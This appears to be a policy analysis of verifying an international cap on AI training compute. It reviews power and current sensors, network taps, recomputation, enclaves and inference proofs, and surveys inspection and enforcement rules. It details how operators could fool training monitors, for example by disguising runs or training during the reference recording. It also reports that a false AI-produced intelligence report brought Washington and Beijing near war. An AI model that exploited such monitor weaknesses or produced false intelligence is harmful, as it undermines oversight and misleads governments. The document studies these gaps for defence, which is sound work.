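The agency can treat sites differently depending on how likely they are to do AI work and how sensitive they are for national security. A weather centre might face lighter checks than a chatbot company. The drafters also want narrow methods where possible, so that inspectors do not pick up military secrets or users' data.

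The strongest part of Article VII is its fallback, under which the operator switches off any chips the agency cannot verify, and the agency keeps checking that they stay off. A chip without power computes nothing and gives off no heat, so an inspector can confirm its state with a meter and a seal. The fallback also means that the operator loses the use of its chips when verification methods are weak. Better verification lets more chips run while the ban is in force, without making the ban stricter.

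### Inspectors, cameras and network taps

The inspectors who check the register and install cameras can also trace the cables between chips. This mainly takes staff time, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But inspectors can learn almost nothing about a running server's calculations by standing next to it.

Network traffic reveals more, because ordinary training needs far more bandwidth than serving text. A cheap meter on each cable could tell the two apart without reading any of the data. Like a bandwidth limit, the meter becomes less useful as developers learn to train with less traffic, and it can't detect work that stays inside a single machine.

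*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya's June 2026 working paper for MIRI, proposes checking the content of the traffic as well. In Cankaya's design, a device called a network tap copies the data passing along a cable. The verifier keeps only a hash of the copy, which is a short code calculated from the data, and the operator stores the data. Any change to the data would change the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.

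Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed evaluation environment. The environment outputs only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on, for example that the data fit the declared job. The operator can't prepare a false record for the inspection, because the verifier already holds the hashes and the operator doesn't know which ones the verifier will pick.

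### What a power meter reveals

Training repeats the same steps for every batch of examples, so the chips' power draw rises and falls with each batch. A sensor outside the machine can record this pattern no matter how the operator has programmed the chips. Counters inside the chips are less trustworthy because the operator controls the hardware. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), getting reliable readings from them would require tamper-resistant equipment that doesn't exist yet.

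A power reading is coarse, which also protects secrets. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, presents this as an advantage when countries fear leaking secrets to each other.

The cheapest way to monitor power use is with one meter for the whole site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that detects the rhythm of training in a facility's power draw and tracks it as it drifts. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of the eight ways they tried to hide the rhythm worked, and at its strongest it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still detected at least 87 per cent of runs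 disguised this way, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

In small trials, this disguise also increased the computation needed to train a model to the same standard by 93 to 267 per cent. That is a deterrent under a cap, because the operator needs more hidden chips or more time. But the power data were simulated, and no one has yet shown that the program works as well on a real site's mixture of jobs, cooling equipment and faults.

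*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same three researchers, covers the amount of computation rather than the kind. It derives an upper limit on how much hidden work is possible given a power record. The limit is much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work, presumably because this shows how much of the power that work needs.

### Kimpson's experiment on a single chip

A sensor on each chip gives a clearer signal than a meter for the whole site. The usual approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of training and inference. Two studies in 2026 reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy this way. But detection fell below 50 per cent for some disguises missing from the examples, and an inspector can't collect examples of every disguise an operator might invent.

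Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records what the declared work looks like and treats anything different as suspicious. Kimpson clipped a current sensor around a power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. In some runs the chip did only declared work, which included idling, processing prompts and generating answers. In others it ran training, either openly or disguised in one of five ways, such as alternating training with declared inference.

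Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of its electrical pattern. A statistical model trained only on declared work scored each new window by how unusual it was. Kimpson then used separate recordings of declared work to set an alarm threshold that 5 per cent of their windows exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, so that isolated unusual windows would not trigger it.

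The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows of prohibited training, including the disguised kinds. On the day reserved for testing, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That last figure is weak evidence about busy chips, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and the single alarm came during that time. The monitor raised no alarms during the less than half an hour of declared inference it watched, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour.

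The method also depends on the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the reference, the monitor sounded the alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the fault is easy to notice.

Other mistakes gave no warning. When Kimpson set the threshold using idle recordings that the model had not learned from, the threshold rose so far that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. An operator could deliberately cause a similar failure by training during the reference recording. When training made up about 5 per cent of the windows that set the threshold, the monitor missed all of the best-disguised training. It still flagged ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it only with that would have concluded that it worked.

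Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording session and make sure no training took place. They would also need to repeat the session, because a short reference recorded on one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson compares this to inspecting nuclear warheads, where checking a warhead against a template is worthless unless the template is authentic.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor reacted to ordinary scientific computing much as it did to training. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not adjusted to evade the detector. A company that serves dozens of models would have to declare and record the pattern of every one.

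### False alarms at a 10,000-chip site

If every chip at a 10,000-chip site had its own monitor, and each monitor gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would produce about 1,140 false alarms an hour, or about 27,000 a day. For the whole site to average one false alarm a day, each monitor would have to average 10,000 days, or about 27 years, between false alarms.

The true number could be very different, because this estimate rests on a single event. If false alarms occur at random, the 95 per cent range is about 29 to 6,300 an hour for the site. Even at the low end, inspectors could not investigate each alarm in person.

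Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because the scores for declared work and training overlap. In Kimpson's data, declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training between 0.66 and 0.71. A threshold high enough to prevent nearly all false alarms would probably also miss the best-disguised training.

Inspectors can instead combine evidence from many chips, since a large training run needs many of them at once. If a false alarm lasts ten seconds, about three of the 10,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment. Inspectors could then respond only when, say, 50 chips were in alarm together. False alarms would almost never reach that threshold by chance, but a hidden run on 1,000 chips would reach it immediately. A run on fewer than 50 chips would go undetected, but it would take at least 19 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

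Inspectors can also wait for an hour of repeated alarms before responding, rather than a few seconds, because a hidden run lasts for weeks. Both rules rely on false alarms on different chips being unrelated, but a software update could change the pattern on every chip in the building at once.

Test-ban negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, because seismographs could not always tell a nuclear test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, recounts that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections gave assurance but also created opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive checks. Governments that argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year are unlikely to accept a monitor that would trigger thousands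 a day.

### Running the declared work again

Recomputation tests the operator's log directly. The verifier reruns part of a declared job on other hardware and compares the results. Scher and Thiergart credit the idea to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. For training, the operator would save the model's weights at intervals, and the verifier would train one saved version on the declared data and check that this produced the next saved version. For inference, the verifier would give the same prompt to the same model and compare the answers.

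The verifier can rerun a random sample of the logged jobs instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of the jobs are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a site that runs a million similar jobs a day, those reruns would add only 0.03 per cent to the day's computation.

An exact match is hard to get because computers round off numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses next. If a verifier tolerates small differences, an operator could hide information in them. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that avoids this problem.

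Recomputation also requires a company's most sensitive material, which it would not give to a rival state. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that methods of this kind work when the verifier has the weights, the full text of the conversation and the random seed used to choose words. Scher and Thiergart suggested rerunning the computations in a data centre that both sides trust, but called this "a tall order".

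Cankaya's design does not require such a data centre. Each side supplies computers it trusts, both sets run the same job in the controlled environment, and the two sides compare the results. If one side has tampered with its computers, the results should differ. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is still a proposal, and one of its stated aims is to expose disagreements in the field.

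Even perfect recomputation confirms only the jobs in the log. An undeclared job never enters the sample.

### Enclaves that report what ran

A secure enclave is a protected mode in which a processor keeps code and data encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read them. When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the loaded software and signs a report with a secret key from the manufacturer. An inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If they match, the inspector knows which program started on that machine without seeing the weights or any conversation.

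Nvidia has offered this feature since the H100 generation. A pilot with Google and the auditing institute AVERI used it to run Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) puts the extra computation at under 5 per cent, citing Nvidia's measurements, and says that the main expense was legal agreements and code review.

The pilot also fell short of its design. The auditors could not inspect some of Google's code because it remained proprietary. Google's services signed and checked the report from the enclave, so the auditors had to rely on the company they were auditing.

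This reliance would be a bigger problem between states. Song points out that an enclave moves trust to the chipmaker's keys and software. A Chinese inspector would have to trust an American company, and an American inspector would have to trust that nobody had extracted a key from a chip under Chinese control. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, today's enclaves offer little protection against skilled physical attacks and are generally impractical for large-scale training or running the largest models. An enclave's report also covers only one machine, so inspectors would need a valid report from every chip on the register.

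### FlashProve and proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply without requiring trust in a chipmaker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. After each reply, it produces a proof that the committed model generates that reply from the user's prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing about the weights.

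Until recently this was far too slow. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, proves about 110 tokens a second on a single H100, or 1,000 tokens from the same model in about nine seconds.

The model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the fingerprint took about 39 minutes to prepare and could be used for roughly 16 million requests. It also reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request took up about 19 megabytes and took 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. An inspector who received a million proofs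 a day would need about 240 threads to keep up.

Making the proofs takes much more computation. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing by the same model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, explains that the baseline is the time needed to read prompts, and that the main test included only one generated token per request. Proving every request would be infeasible for a large service. Proving one request in 1,000, chosen at random after the reply, would add about 7 to 9 per cent to GPU time.

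The proof covers a simplified version of the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Anthropic checked 192 replies from the ordinary version, and none matched the simplified version's top choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to change how it serves the model or accept a looser check. FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens of context, and it hides the weights but not the design of the network.

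Other systems make different compromises. *Sable* (2026) proves sequences of 4,096 tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Song's system proves only a random sample of the steps in a computation and works with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but with its standard settings it accepts replies in which nearly half of the computation is wrong.

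### Why a valid proof leaves room for other work

Anthropic said proofs of inference could become part of a "toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports. These proofs would help show that the model in service is the one inspectors approved, but they do not rule out other activity at the facility.

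Song writes that his proofs establish that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. A site with 10,000 chips could use 5,000 to answer its customers and the rest to train a banned model. Every reply would come with a valid proof, but the proofs would show no evidence of the other 5,000 chips, because each proof covers only the calculation behind that reply.

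Inspectors may not be able to close the gap by calculating how many chips the proven replies required, because a chip generating replies spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. In one of Kimpson's disguises, training used this spare capacity. A full log of chip-hours could therefore be accurate and still omit prohibited work.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, any one of which would convince its author that checks on inference substantially slowed hidden training:

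- tests that account for more than 95 per cent of a chip's computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- rerunning replies strictly enough to cut their capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 per cent.

Each of these three checks would take away something hidden training needs. Tests that keep a chip busy leave little capacity for other work. Wiping the memory destroys a training run's progress unless the operator has stored it elsewhere. Strict reruns make it hard for chips to pass training data to one another inside ordinary replies. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a related approach, in which the verifier tests what a chip holds in its memory or obtains proof that the operator has erased it.

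### Six layers of verification

Each of these methods has a gap, so Baker and colleagues (2025), in a RAND report, propose using six at once. One uses the security features built into AI chips, such as enclaves. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, such as network taps and power sensors. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

As in the search for hidden chips, the layers help most if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation. If all six fail independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.3⁶, or 0.07 per cent. If three of them rely on the same manufacturer's key and somebody steals it, only the other three still work, and the chance rises to 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, nearly 40 times as high.

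A current sensor is much less precise than an enclave, but it is still useful alongside one because the two are independent. An attack on the chip's software can falsify the enclave's report but cannot change a reading on the inspector's own sensor. A whistleblower may know about a secret project that neither device picked up.

But Kimpson's results show that the layers are not completely separate. The current sensor is reliable only if inspectors were present for the reference recording, so a government that deceives them at that stage also defeats the sensor. Inspectors would have to look for such links and then check each shared step in more than one way.

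### What is ready and what needs years

| Method | What outsiders can learn | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | How many chips are present and whether they are off | Usable now |
| Traffic meters and bandwidth limits | Whether chips exchange enough data for ordinary large-scale training | Near-term, using existing network equipment |
| Site power meter | Whether the site's power draw has the rhythm of training | Tested in simulation |
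| Current sensor on each chip | Whether a chip departs from its declared work | Tested on one chip |
| Recomputation with network taps | Whether declared jobs give the recorded results | Designs and early prototypes |
| Secure enclaves | Which program started on a machine | On sale, but too weak against a state |
| Cryptographic proofs | Which model produced a reply | Research prototype |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. The 2026 experiments have made several of these methods more plausible, but none has been tested against a government that studied the detector and adapted to it. Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years of serious effort still seems reasonable.

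A treaty that took effect now would have to rely on the top two rows and on Article VII's fallback. Inspectors could keep surplus chips off, limit the bandwidth between the groups of chips that stay on, and install power meters mainly to gather data for later. A company could keep serving customers from bandwidth-limited groups, but its largest training clusters would probably sit idle.

Enclaves and random reruns could be the next methods used to check companies under one government, which can punish false reports and doesn't need protection from its own chipmakers. Between rival governments, both methods need stronger hardware, and sensors need trials at sites with thousands of chips and many kinds of work. Verifying approved training is further off because most recent prototypes deal with inference. The future research directions that participants listed at the AViD workshop in May still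 included evidence of how much computation a training run had used.

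## Inspection and enforcement across borders

When a sensor in a foreign data centre raises an alarm, people have to work out what it means and governments have to respond. An international agency can inspect on behalf of every member state, as the IAEA does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Or rivals can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that combines the two models. A technical body would coordinate the checks and collect the results, while the United States and China would also run their own verification with help from their intelligence services.

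| | International agency | Mutual inspection | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the instruments | The agency | The rival government | The technical body chooses them; both powers also use their own |
| Who holds the data | The agency, in confidence | The rival government | The technical body, which passes everything to both powers |
| Who can order a special inspection | The agency and its board | Either side, within agreed limits | The United States and China jointly |
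| Who judges a suspected breach | The board | Each government for itself | The two powers jointly, and each for itself |

An international agency suits states that have no spy satellites and trust neither power. It can also work on a large scale, since the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with some 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Mutual inspection suits two rivals that would not trust anyone else's findings. For 13 years under the INF Treaty, inspectors could stand at the gates of former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but they could not go inside. This was enough for missiles, which have to go out through the gate, but inspectors at a data centre need closer access because a trained model can be sent out over a cable.

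### One suspected breach, step by step

Suppose an American company has declared that it uses a site with 10,000 H100s only to serve customers, and sensors on 1,000 of the chips begin to show a pattern that resembles training. An agency on the IAEA model would keep the readings confidential while its staff checked for a fault. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the technical body has to give China everything it receives, so the Chinese government would see the readings at about the same time as the US government.

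The first signal could also come from a satellite or an informant. Parties would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, a rule that Scher and colleagues take from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The IAEA has also relied on intelligence from member states to investigate undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea, but its rules don't protect informants from their own governments. The AI agreement would void any contract that forbids employees to report a breach, and would offer informants and their families asylum. The asylum offer has some precedent in an American law of 1992, which set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

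China then sends its concern to the United States, the technical body's director-general and the governing council. The United States must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Most alarms should end at this stage, since the company might show that the chips were running a scientific simulation, which Kimpson's current sensor also flagged.

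If China isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approves, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments have to approve the team's members, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

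Even if the council decides at once, inspectors might not arrive until six days after the complaint. A thousand H100s need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the visit would come about a fifth of the way through a banned run. If all 10,000 chips were training, they would finish in under three days, before the explanation was due. Scher and colleagues say that the five-day deadline may have to be shorter. At a declared site, the technical body can act faster by ordering the operator to switch off chips that nobody can verify. But the United States and China can each veto that body's decisions, so in this case the United States could keep its own company's chips on.

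A challenge inspection also needs consensus on a council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so neither country can be inspected without its own consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Both countries have accepted that rule for chemical weapons, but they might not accept it for data centres, which hold far more that a rival would like to see. A refusal would still give the other country some evidence from which to draw its own conclusions.

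After a visit, the council can ask the technical body for more documents, closed technical sessions and a recommendation. The council then decides, again by consensus, whether the state broke the agreement. If the site were in the United States, Washington could veto the finding, and China would have to judge for itself, as it would under mutual inspection. If the site were in Brazil, the two powers could agree on a finding and Brazil would have no vote. The formal procedure is therefore strongest against countries without a vote, which are also the least likely to build superintelligence.

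### How much doubt to accept

Twenty inspections a year is more than either side proposed in 1963, when Moscow offered three and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article by Daley in War on the Rocks, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, rather than figures from seismic experts. The figure of 20 is also a political judgment. If a country had 200 suspicious sites and only one was in breach, 20 random inspections would have a 10 per cent chance of including it. The quality of the leads matters more than the number of visits, and a run of false alarms could use up the year's allowance.

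The IAEA expresses the uncertainty it will accept as a quantity of material and a time to detect its diversion. For plutonium, the quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might take, and the agency aims to detect diversion within about a month if the material is close to usable in a weapon. An AI treaty could set a similar goal, such as a 90 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁴ FLOP within four weeks. Four weekly checks would meet this goal if each independently had a 44 per cent chance of detecting the run, since 1 − 0.56⁴ ≈ 0.90.

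Larger sites make the goal much harder to meet. With 10,000 chips the run takes less than three days, so inspectors would need daily checks, each with at least a 54 per cent chance of success, and the last would come at about the time the run ended. A treaty would have to state its goal separately for sites of different sizes. Harack and colleagues estimate that rules on data-centre computations need five more years of work. This also suggests that an early treaty should publish a modest goal and tighten it as the equipment improves, so that governments do not promise their legislatures more certainty than inspectors can deliver.

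### Chips abroad and rented chips

Scher and colleagues would require a host country to declare every large cluster on its territory, and each country to stop companies within its jurisdiction from training above the limit. If an American company kept 5,000 chips in Malaysia and trained a banned model on them, both governments would have failed to meet their obligations. But only Malaysia could admit the inspectors, and the visit would count towards its limit of 20. A small country that hosts data centres for many other countries could use up its limit on inspections of foreign companies.

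When chips are rented, the customer may be in a third country. Suppose a developer trains one model on chips rented in three countries, using 4 × 10²³ FLOP in each. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ exceeds the cap, but each host sees only a job small enough to be approved. Daley describes this as a problem of accounting and attribution, which better detection of secret sites would not solve. Under the MIRI text, each part would need advance approval, and inspectors should notice if they received the same training code from three places. If each government policed only its own territory and they did not pool their reports, none would detect the breach.

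The rules on research cover such arrangements more explicitly. If a company in one country employs a researcher in a second who operates chips in a third, Scher and colleagues say each of the three states is responsible for preventing its part of any banned work.

Current American rules depend on who the customer is. The Commerce Department's interim rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, is aimed at data centres in third countries. The treaty would mostly replace this approach. Any sale of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, because inspectors would monitor the chips wherever they went. This would give China, which in November could buy nothing more advanced than Nvidia's H200 under licence, a strong reason to join, but it would probably be one of the hardest clauses for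 Washington to accept. The United States would keep its veto over sales of chipmaking equipment, which would need the council's consensus because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

### Military sites

A government that wanted to break the agreement would probably do so inside a military or intelligence facility, where it already has guards, secrecy and an excuse to keep foreigners out. Inspectors could also do the most harm at these sites. Scher and colleagues expect that some agencies will want no monitoring of their data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues would not exempt sensitive sites, but they would allow more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits.

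The compromise makes human inspection weakest where the temptation to cheat is greatest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a different drawback, that other members may think it unfair if some sites face lighter checks. Capping the number of chips a country may keep under the special rules could limit both problems. Inspectors could then accept more doubt about how those chips were used, because there would be too few chips to complete a banned run quickly.

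### States that stay out

The NPT has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and later left. Scher and colleagues consider it unacceptable for even one country to build superintelligence outside a treaty in this way. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China, without global enforcement, might gain a couple of years.

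Countries' main incentive for joining is access to hardware. Members could own and make AI chips under supervision, and would by default refuse to export chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, although members could later cut off access to those chips and even to finished models. A country that mainly wants AI services could therefore stay outside for some time without losing much, but one that wants its own data centres could not.

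A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, but the draft says that only members may own chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and it lets members act against states that never signed. It encourages but does not require members to monitor non-members. Scher and colleagues think a requirement would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because any government that believed in the danger would want to do so anyway.

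### From sanctions to force

If the council finds a breach, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations to sabotage a project, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A member that has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may take such action without waiting for the council. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans, or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

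The draft requires any use of force to be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at stopping the project, and forbids using it as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The attacker has to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack had gone too far.

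The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a state that secretly trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would count as pursuing superintelligence. The proportionality requirement ought to rule out an air strike over such a model, but the attacking government would be the first to judge whether a strike was proportionate.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI base the right to act on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the threat may develop so fast that a state has to act in advance. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed whether it permits a strike before one happens. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which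 the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iranian centrifuges.

All of these targets were in countries without nuclear weapons. The attacks show that states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but they are poor evidence about what would happen if China bombed a data centre in Virginia or the United States bombed one in Guizhou. The 2025 strikes also did not settle the dispute with Iran. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump was speaking of talks that might cover how to end "the Iran war".

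A treaty that authorised strikes based on "credible evidence" would also make false intelligence more dangerous, particularly if the clarification procedure took longer than the suspected training run. According to a separate article in War on the Rocks (2026), Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026 over an intelligence report that an AI system had produced and that was false.

In reply to the objection about escalation, Scher and colleagues say that states will defend themselves regardless of any treaty, so it is better to write down when they may use force and when they must stop. They also argue that clear consequences should deter cheating, making strikes less likely, and that attackers could probably disable a data centre without much collateral damage. These are fair arguments for having rules. But members would also agree not to treat a "measured" attack as a provocation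 or retaliate against it, and that promise is much harder to believe. A government whose building had just been bombed would decide for itself whether to retaliate, and between nuclear powers that decision could matter more than anything the AI was doing.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council with the IAEA's governing board, which has 35 members and no vetoes. The council begins with two members, each with a veto. These two fund the organisation and appoint its director-general, who serves a four-year term, renewable once, and whom they may recall at any time. They can also amend the treaty by agreement between themselves. The treaty's other members may send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but the council doesn't have to adopt their proposals.

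A country such as India or France would therefore put its chips under inspection and accept any changes the United States and China later made. It would also have to trust two competitors with everything the technical body learned about its AI industry. Scher and colleagues answer that the structure reflects where power over AI already lies, and that a small council can act quickly. They expect the council to expand and leave its eventual membership to negotiation, since they accept that major powers will join only if joining serves their interests. Acting quickly is an advantage when a training run may last three days, but two rivals who must agree on everything are not obviously quicker than a larger board that can outvote a member who objects.

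A related objection is that the agreement would subject people as well as machines to surveillance. American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers, and the technical body's research division could monitor former researchers' employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, while some 70,000 people attend the top conferences, so the number under observation would depend heavily on how broadly officials defined the group to be monitored.

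They reply that governments already do similar things. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and from 1994 an international centre gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, partly to keep them from selling their skills. The scientists' programme is the more encouraging precedent because it offered them a salary instead of only a threat. The power plant comparison is less reassuring because those inspectors monitor a reactor, not a person's career. The draft also lets the home state sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct. That might protect a researcher from foreign bullying, but it would also discourage anyone from reporting the home state.

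### What inspection gives away

Daley thinks better instruments may not solve one problem with AI verification. He starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to trust the rival, but what it sees may also help it in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some technologies make this worse. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to identify, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspectorate.

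Outsiders can see AI data centres and count their chips, but the same chips may run commercial services, intelligence analysis and military applications. An inspector who checks that a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how fast the country could assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

Daley adds that these difficulties make one another worse. Hiding more of the data protects secrets but leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis reduces that doubt, but it also extracts more secrets from data that looked harmless, such as the timing of a laboratory's experiments from a long series of routine reports. The inspected state therefore has to worry about what its rival's future systems will find in old records. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite any remaining doubt to demand more access.

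He proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it conjecture that this can work against a hostile government.

The privacy-preserving checks described earlier partly meet the objection. Suppose a sealed device at each site answers yes or no once a day to whether the work matched the declaration. Even if an operator or a spy misused it to send messages, the device could release only 365 bits a year. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters fill about 1.1 trillion bits, at 16 bits per parameter. At a site that keeps the rules, the answer is the same every day, so a rival learns almost nothing beyond the compliance it wanted to confirm. Daley's fear is therefore overstated for the most valuable secrets,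 the weights and code, provided that both sides can trust the device.

His argument holds up better when the device answers "no". A bare "no" doesn't show whether a banned run, a broken sensor or an unusual customer caused it, so inspectors have to ask for records or a visit, and that is when secrets leak. The more detail the device withholds, the fewer alarms inspectors can explain remotely. If false alarms were as frequent as in Kimpson's experiment, a system designed to protect secrets could send inspectors into the building every week, so keeping false alarms rare also helps protect secrets. Declarations also leak information, since a register of chips shows a country's capacity however carefully the devices filter their readings.

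Scher and colleagues want each inspector to report only relevant information (filterability), but they also require the technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. The body may request copies of a model during an approved run, and under this rule both states would get them. Another article says that no state will get access to models it did not train, so the drafters presumably didn't intend the copies to be shared, but the two clauses conflict. It would be safer to leave the raw data with the operator and give the body only hashes and answers to its questions.

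Daley tests his argument on an agreement much weaker than a cap, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. Even this agreement requires both countries to value warning of each other's runs more than the chance to surprise each other. If a leading state expects its advantage to become permanent, it gains little by giving warning, however well the monitoring equipment protects its secrets.

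### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American leaders describe their position in similar terms. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead over China at a year or more and said of sharing, "I'm not looking to open it up".

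The White House announced that the US and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both and said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. The July break-in at Hugging Face would be an obvious test case.

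On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides planned to use the dialogue to exchange views on how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control, and would set up the incident channel. VOA reported that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet.

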